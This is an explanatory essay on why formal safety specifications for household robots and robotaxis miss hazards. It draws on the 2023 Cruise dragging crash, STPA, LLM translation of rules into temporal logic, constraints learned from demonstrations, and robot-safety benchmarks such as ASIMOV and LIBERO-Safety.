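A robot can also cause harm by not acting. Suppose a robot arm is about to take a bread knife off a table when a toddler reaches for it. The arm must stay at least ten centimetres from the toddler's hand, so it leaves the knife where it is. Engineers could add a deadline for removing knives when a child arrives, but then the arm might have to break either the deadline or the distance rule.

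### What a proof starts from

A verifier for a safety layer checks a statement of this form:

every behaviour that the model permits satisfies the specification.

To rule out the five errors, engineers would need a different statement:

every behaviour that harms someone violates the specification.

A computer cannot check the second statement, because "harms someone" is not a formula. If engineers had a correct formula for harm, they would use it as the specification, and someone would still have to judge whether it was correct. Young uses information theory to argue that any specification of an ambiguous concept like "harm" is necessarily incomplete.

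Software can detect some signs of a bad specification, such as two rules that contradict each other or a set of rules that a motionless arm would satisfy. It can't detect that the rules have left out a hazard, such as candles.

An experiment with the plan checker VIRF illustrates how much depends on the rules. Wu and colleagues kept the checker's logic the same and changed only its rules. With rules drawn from safety documents, 11.0% of plans contained hazardous actions, hardly fewer than the 11.9% without the checker. Handwritten rules reduced the figure to 1.0%, and using both sets together reduced it to zero. These results also depend on which hazards the benchmark includes. Many of the rules drawn from documents concerned food hygiene and chemicals, which the benchmark's kitchen tasks leave out, so those rules may have been useful without affecting the result.

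Specification errors also occur in formally verified software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They also looked for mistakes in the verified protocols and found none.

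The proofs therefore worked as intended, and the bugs came from the assumptions behind them. Three of the 16 bugs were in the specifications, even though these described messages and stored data, which are much easier to define than injuries. Fonseca and colleagues also built a testing tool for these unproven parts, and it could detect 13 of the bugs. Ordinary testing can therefore find many of the mistakes that a proof misses, if testers know where to look.

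### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. A hit-and-run driver in the next lane had struck her first and thrown her into the taxi's path. The taxi's operator, Cruise (2024), later published an investigation that it had commissioned, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. It gives this sequence:

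1. The taxi began to brake a quarter of a second before it reached her and hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).
2. It came to a stop 1.78 seconds after the impact.
3. A twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, a manoeuvre intended to get the car out of traffic.
4. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Her body was holding back one of the wheels, and the car stopped when its software detected that the wheels were turning by different amounts.

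Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the taxi might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash.

The perception error was about where the taxi had hit her. Just before the impact, the car's body hid all but her raised leg from the laser scanners that the collision software relied on. The software placed her beside the car and registered a side impact. The taxi would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after this side impact it was supposed to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane and could have stayed there, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place.

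The manoeuvre had a design problem that better sensors would not have removed. Cruise's collision software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so its failure to recognise her as a person did not change its response. Cruise had designed the car so that it could hit a possible pedestrian and drive on without waiting for remote staff to look at the video. Koopman calls this a poor approach to safety and recommends waiting briefly for remote assistance. Koopman also says the system should know where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone under the car, before the car moves again.

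The taxi would not have dragged the person if the software had registered a frontal impact. A rule to stay put after hitting a possible pedestrian would also have prevented the dragging, even with the wrong impact location. Changing the rule is the more robust correction, because sensors will sometimes fail right after a crash, when the person is too close for them to detect.

The taxi was trying to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman explains that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal. Pulling over often reduces risk, since other drivers can run into a car stopped in a traffic lane. Koopman also suspects that complaints about stranded robotaxis blocking streets influenced the design. Pulling over was therefore reasonable in many situations but terrible in this one. Even afterwards, according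 to Koopman, some Cruise staff dismissed the situation as an "insane hypothetical" when they discussed how impractical it would be to track a pedestrian through such a collision.

If Cruise had proved that its cars always carry out the prescribed response to the type of collision they detect, the car's behavior that evening would have been consistent with the proof.

### Searching for hazards systematically

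Engineers have methods for finding hazards before an accident happens. Under ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing the risks of machinery, they define the limits of the machine's use and then look for hazards in every phase of its life, from transport to scrapping. The standard lists typical hazards, such as crushing, burns, noise and dangerous substances, to help them. An engineer working through the items on heat and fire may well think of the candle. However, the lists are based on experience with earlier machines, few of which took spoken instructions from a family.

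System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the commands that control a system. The analysts consider four ways in which each command could lead to harm:

- The system needs the command and doesn't get it.
- The system gets the command when it is dangerous.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
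- The command ends too soon or lasts too long.

An analyst using STPA considers how giving a command, or not giving it, could cause harm. Giving the arm's "stop" command could trap someone's fingers, and not giving the "pick up the knife" command could leave the knife within the toddler's reach. STPA is therefore good at uncovering badly chosen safe states and harm from not acting, which people easily miss when they only list forbidden states.

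The work grows quickly. An arm with 12 commands and 10 kinds of situation gives 12 × 4 × 10 = 480 combinations. A team could review them all for a machine with one job, but a VLA accepts any instruction someone can put into words, so nobody can list all its situations. Both methods also depend on their users' imagination, and neither can show that the resulting list is complete.

### Language models that translate rules

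Once people agree on a rule in English, someone has to write it in logic. Large language models are now the most common tool for this, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), and they outperform earlier neural translators. Their error rates vary widely. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) reports that translators got about 15% of formulas wrong in SpaTiaL, a language for spatial relationships, and about 2% and 48% wrong in two kinds of temporal logic.

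Even the lowest of these rates is a problem for a long specification. If nobody had checked VIRF's 92 machine-written rules and each independently had a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would have been about 84%.

The mistakes can be hard to spot. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that several models translated most requirements in its benchmark almost perfectly but often reversed the "if" and the "then" in one of them. For the arm, a correct rule might be

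G(hand_near → gripper_still),

which means that whenever a hand is near, the gripper is still. The reversed rule is

G(gripper_still → hand_near).

Suppose a robot arm's gripper must be stopped whenever a hand is near, but an engineer reverses the implication and writes that a hand must be near whenever the gripper is stopped. The reversed rule allows the gripper to keep moving when a hand is near and forbids it to rest when nobody is there. The two formulas look almost the same, and a verifier could prove that the arm obeys either one.

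*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that models succeed less often at translating English into formulas as the formulas get more complex, for example when they nest more temporal operators. The length of the English sentence predicted success less reliably. A short sentence such as "don't put the plates down until the glass has been moved, unless someone asks" can therefore be more likely to be mistranslated than a long sentence with a simple formula.

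Sometimes the English requirement is itself unclear. *LTLGuard* (2026) identified a benchmark requirement that ends "but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover". None of its translators reproduced the expected formula, and its developers couldn't work out what the sentence meant even with the reference answer.

Engineers can catch many translation errors by using software to generate examples of what a formula permits and forbids. For the reversed rule, one permitted example would show the gripper moving beside a hand, which anyone could recognise as wrong. *SCP-NL2TL* accepts a translation only if its confidence score passes a threshold calibrated on known cases. Like other uses of conformal prediction, this requires new rules to resemble those used for calibration.

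Even a perfect translation of the English rules would omit the candle if the rules didn't mention it. RoboGuard would also omit it if its language model failed to identify the danger. Making proofs require less work would not correct these omissions.

### Rules inferred from demonstrations

People follow many safety rules that they would never think to write down, so some researchers try to infer the rules from what people do. Suppose several people steer a robot arm carrying a full glass from a table to a counter, and all of them avoid the direct route, which passes over a person's lap, a laptop and a candle. If they wanted the shortest acceptable route, at least one of those places must be forbidden. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) use this reasoning in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. They assume that demonstrators minimize some quantity, such as distance, without breaking the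 rules. Any route that a demonstrator could have taken and that would have reduced this quantity further must therefore break some rule.

Seven different rules could explain the detour, because the forbidden places could be any one of the three, any two, or all of them (2³ − 1 = 7). If someone later carries a glass over the laptop, three possible rules remain, which forbid the lap, the candle, or both. With 20 avoided places instead of three, there would be more than a million possible rules to begin with.

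More demonstrations help narrow down what is forbidden only if people happen to act in ways that reveal it. A person who carried a glass over a laptop may have been careless or had steadier hands than the robot, so the demonstration doesn't show that the robot can safely do the same. The inference also assumes that the researchers know what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. If they took a detour because the joystick was awkward, there may be nothing forbidden on the direct route.

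If a cautious designer forbade every place that no demonstrator visited, the arm could do little except repeat the demonstrated routes. It would still have no rule for situations that nobody demonstrated, and few people would agree to demonstrate dangerous ones, such as handling a bread knife while a toddler is climbing onto the table.

### Benchmarks of common sense

Google DeepMind's robotics team describes the everyday constraints on a robot among people as "innumerable" in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). The team lets a large model judge what is dangerous in each situation, while separate low-level systems prevent collisions. The company's ASIMOV benchmarks measure how good that judgement is. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version, which based its questions about injuries on 338,265 cases that American emergency departments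 recorded in 2023.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presented a harder version with 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 images. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from a grandmother's pill case in his mouth. Five people rated each written scenario, and the team discarded scenarios on which the raters disagreed too much. The main results are from September 2025 and cover GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and smaller models.

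| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose the likeliest injury from a list, given a written scenario | 92.3% correct, average of the three largest models |
| Judge whether the risk is severe | 88.7% correct, average of the three largest models |
| Judge how a proposed action would change the risk | 74% correct, best model |
| Judge how severe an injury would be after the action | 66% correct, best model |
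| Point to suitable objects without breaking the robot's stated physical limits | Limits broken in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The models were much better at recognising a danger described in writing than at judging what to do about it. In the videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury was off by 0.75 seconds on average. An arm moving at 0.8 metres per second travels 60 cm in that time. The 92.3% also overstates how well a model would write a specification, because the test supplied a list that contained the right answer and a robot in a kitchen would not have one.

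These scores are more than a year old, and newer models probably do better. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports "significant gains" in following safety instructions and on a benchmark about human proximity. The previous model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google DeepMind (2026) released in April, was the most accurate of the eleven models that Tabbara and colleagues tested on images of failures. It correctly classified 95.2% of the harmless images but missed more than four in ten failures. RoboBrain 2.0 detected 85.6% of the failures but also misclassified 64.4% of the harmless images as failures, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would often stop unnecessarily.

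In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what robots do as well as what models recognise. They trained eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free simulated demonstrations and ran them on 60 tasks. Any violation of a safety rule ended the run and counted as a failure. The table gives the percentage of runs that π0.5, the best of the eight, finished without a violation.

| Kind of task | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
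|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object by a safe part | 78.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% |
| Work with a simulated person | 84.7% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Avoid clutter on the table | 58.0% | 62.7% | 56.7% |
| Avoid a hand that is holding something | 55.3% | 58.7% | 51.3% |

Most failures in the hand-avoidance tasks happened without a collision. At level 2, π0.5 failed in 48.7% of runs but collided in only 10.0%. The robot often hesitated, moved back and forth until time ran out, or moved its arm into a position it could not continue from. A conventional motion planner that knew the exact position of everything finished 87% of runs without a single collision. So for a rule as clear as "don't touch the hand", an explicit method with good information still does far better than the best learned policy.

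Another 15 tasks tested whether models would refuse unsafe instructions. A smaller version of RoboBrain 2.0 refused 80% of openly malicious instructions, 40% of those with a physical hazard and 20% of those with a subtle trap. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56%, 72% and 36% respectively. Both are much smaller than the leading general-purpose models, so these results are weak evidence of how well the most capable models would do.

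Benchmarks like these can show that a robot lacks common sense, but a perfect score would show only that it handles the hazards the designers included. Designers cannot yet include some hazards. Wu and colleagues point out that their household simulator cannot represent bacteria spreading from raw meat to other food.

### What explicit rules are good for

Supporters of symbolic safety layers can accept most of this and still prefer written rules. An inspector, a customer or a competitor can read a specification and point out a missing rule. Testers can check each rule separately. After an accident, investigators can find the rule that failed, and engineers can change it on every robot at once.

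The Cruise crash supports this argument. Exponent could trace the dragging to the taxi's response to one kind of collision because Cruise had written that response down. A month after the crash, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. The same taxi also had a fault that was harder to trace. Koopman found that it had more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was walking across its lane, because a neural network predicted that she would be gone in time. To change that prediction, engineers would need to retrain the network on new data and check that it had not become worse at something else. They could more easily add a rule that the car slows down for anyone on a crossing. California law already requires drivers to slow down or take other care in that situation.

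The argument is strongest in a structured workplace. A factory arm has one job, a known tool and trained adults around it. It would injure people mostly by hitting or crushing them, and a short list of limits on speed, distance and force covers those injuries. Engineers can check the list against decades of accident records. A specification can therefore prevent most of the harm this machine could do without defining harm in general.

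These limits would still help at home, but many accidents there do not involve being struck. Jindal and colleagues cite the National Safety Council, which counted 62 million injuries and nearly 250,000 preventable deaths in the United States in 2023. Typically more than half of these deaths happen at home, and the leading causes are falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning. Robots caused hardly any of them, but a robot that hands out medicine, mops the stairs or runs a bath could contribute to each of these kinds of accident, and limiting the speed of its gripper would not prevent them.

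Engineers can write more rules for hazards that they can name and sensors can detect, such as flames, blades and hot pans. They can also limit the robot's tasks. An arm that moves only plates and empty glasses, and refuses everything else, needs a far shorter specification than one that does whatever the family asks. Limiting the tasks is the most dependable way to bring the factory's advantages into a home, but it gives up much of the flexibility that makes a VLA attractive.

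### Evidence that a specification is complete enough

No test can show that a specification covers every harm, but engineers can estimate how much it misses by having two teams list hazards independently. Suppose the first team finds 40 hazards and the second finds 30, with 24 on both lists. The second team has then found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it has also found 60% of all hazards, there are about 50 in total. The two teams have found 46 between them, so about four are missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same hazards, which is likely if they trained at the same company.

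Incident records can also be used to estimate the chance that the next incident will be of an entirely new kind. Under a rule that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised, this chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of incidents. If a robot's 400 recorded accidents and near misses include 12 kinds that have happened only once, the chance is about 3%, so even a specification that handles all 400 is still incomplete.

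The most direct evidence would come from accidents that harmed someone. Engineers could take a random sample of real household accidents, describe each one in the specification's terms, and count how many the specification would have forbidden. If it forbids all of 300 independent cases, they can say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 1% of such accidents. Cases are not hard to find, since the injury database behind ASIMOV collects about 500,000 reports a year. If the specification misses any accidents in the sample, the engineers have to revise it and test it on a new sample, because it will do well on the cases used to revise it.

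Those reports describe accidents that people had without a robot. A robot arm may cause new kinds of accident, for example by holding on to a glass while someone tries to pull it away. So the engineers would also need supervised trials in real homes, in which observers record every injury, breakage and near miss, whether or not the robot broke a rule.
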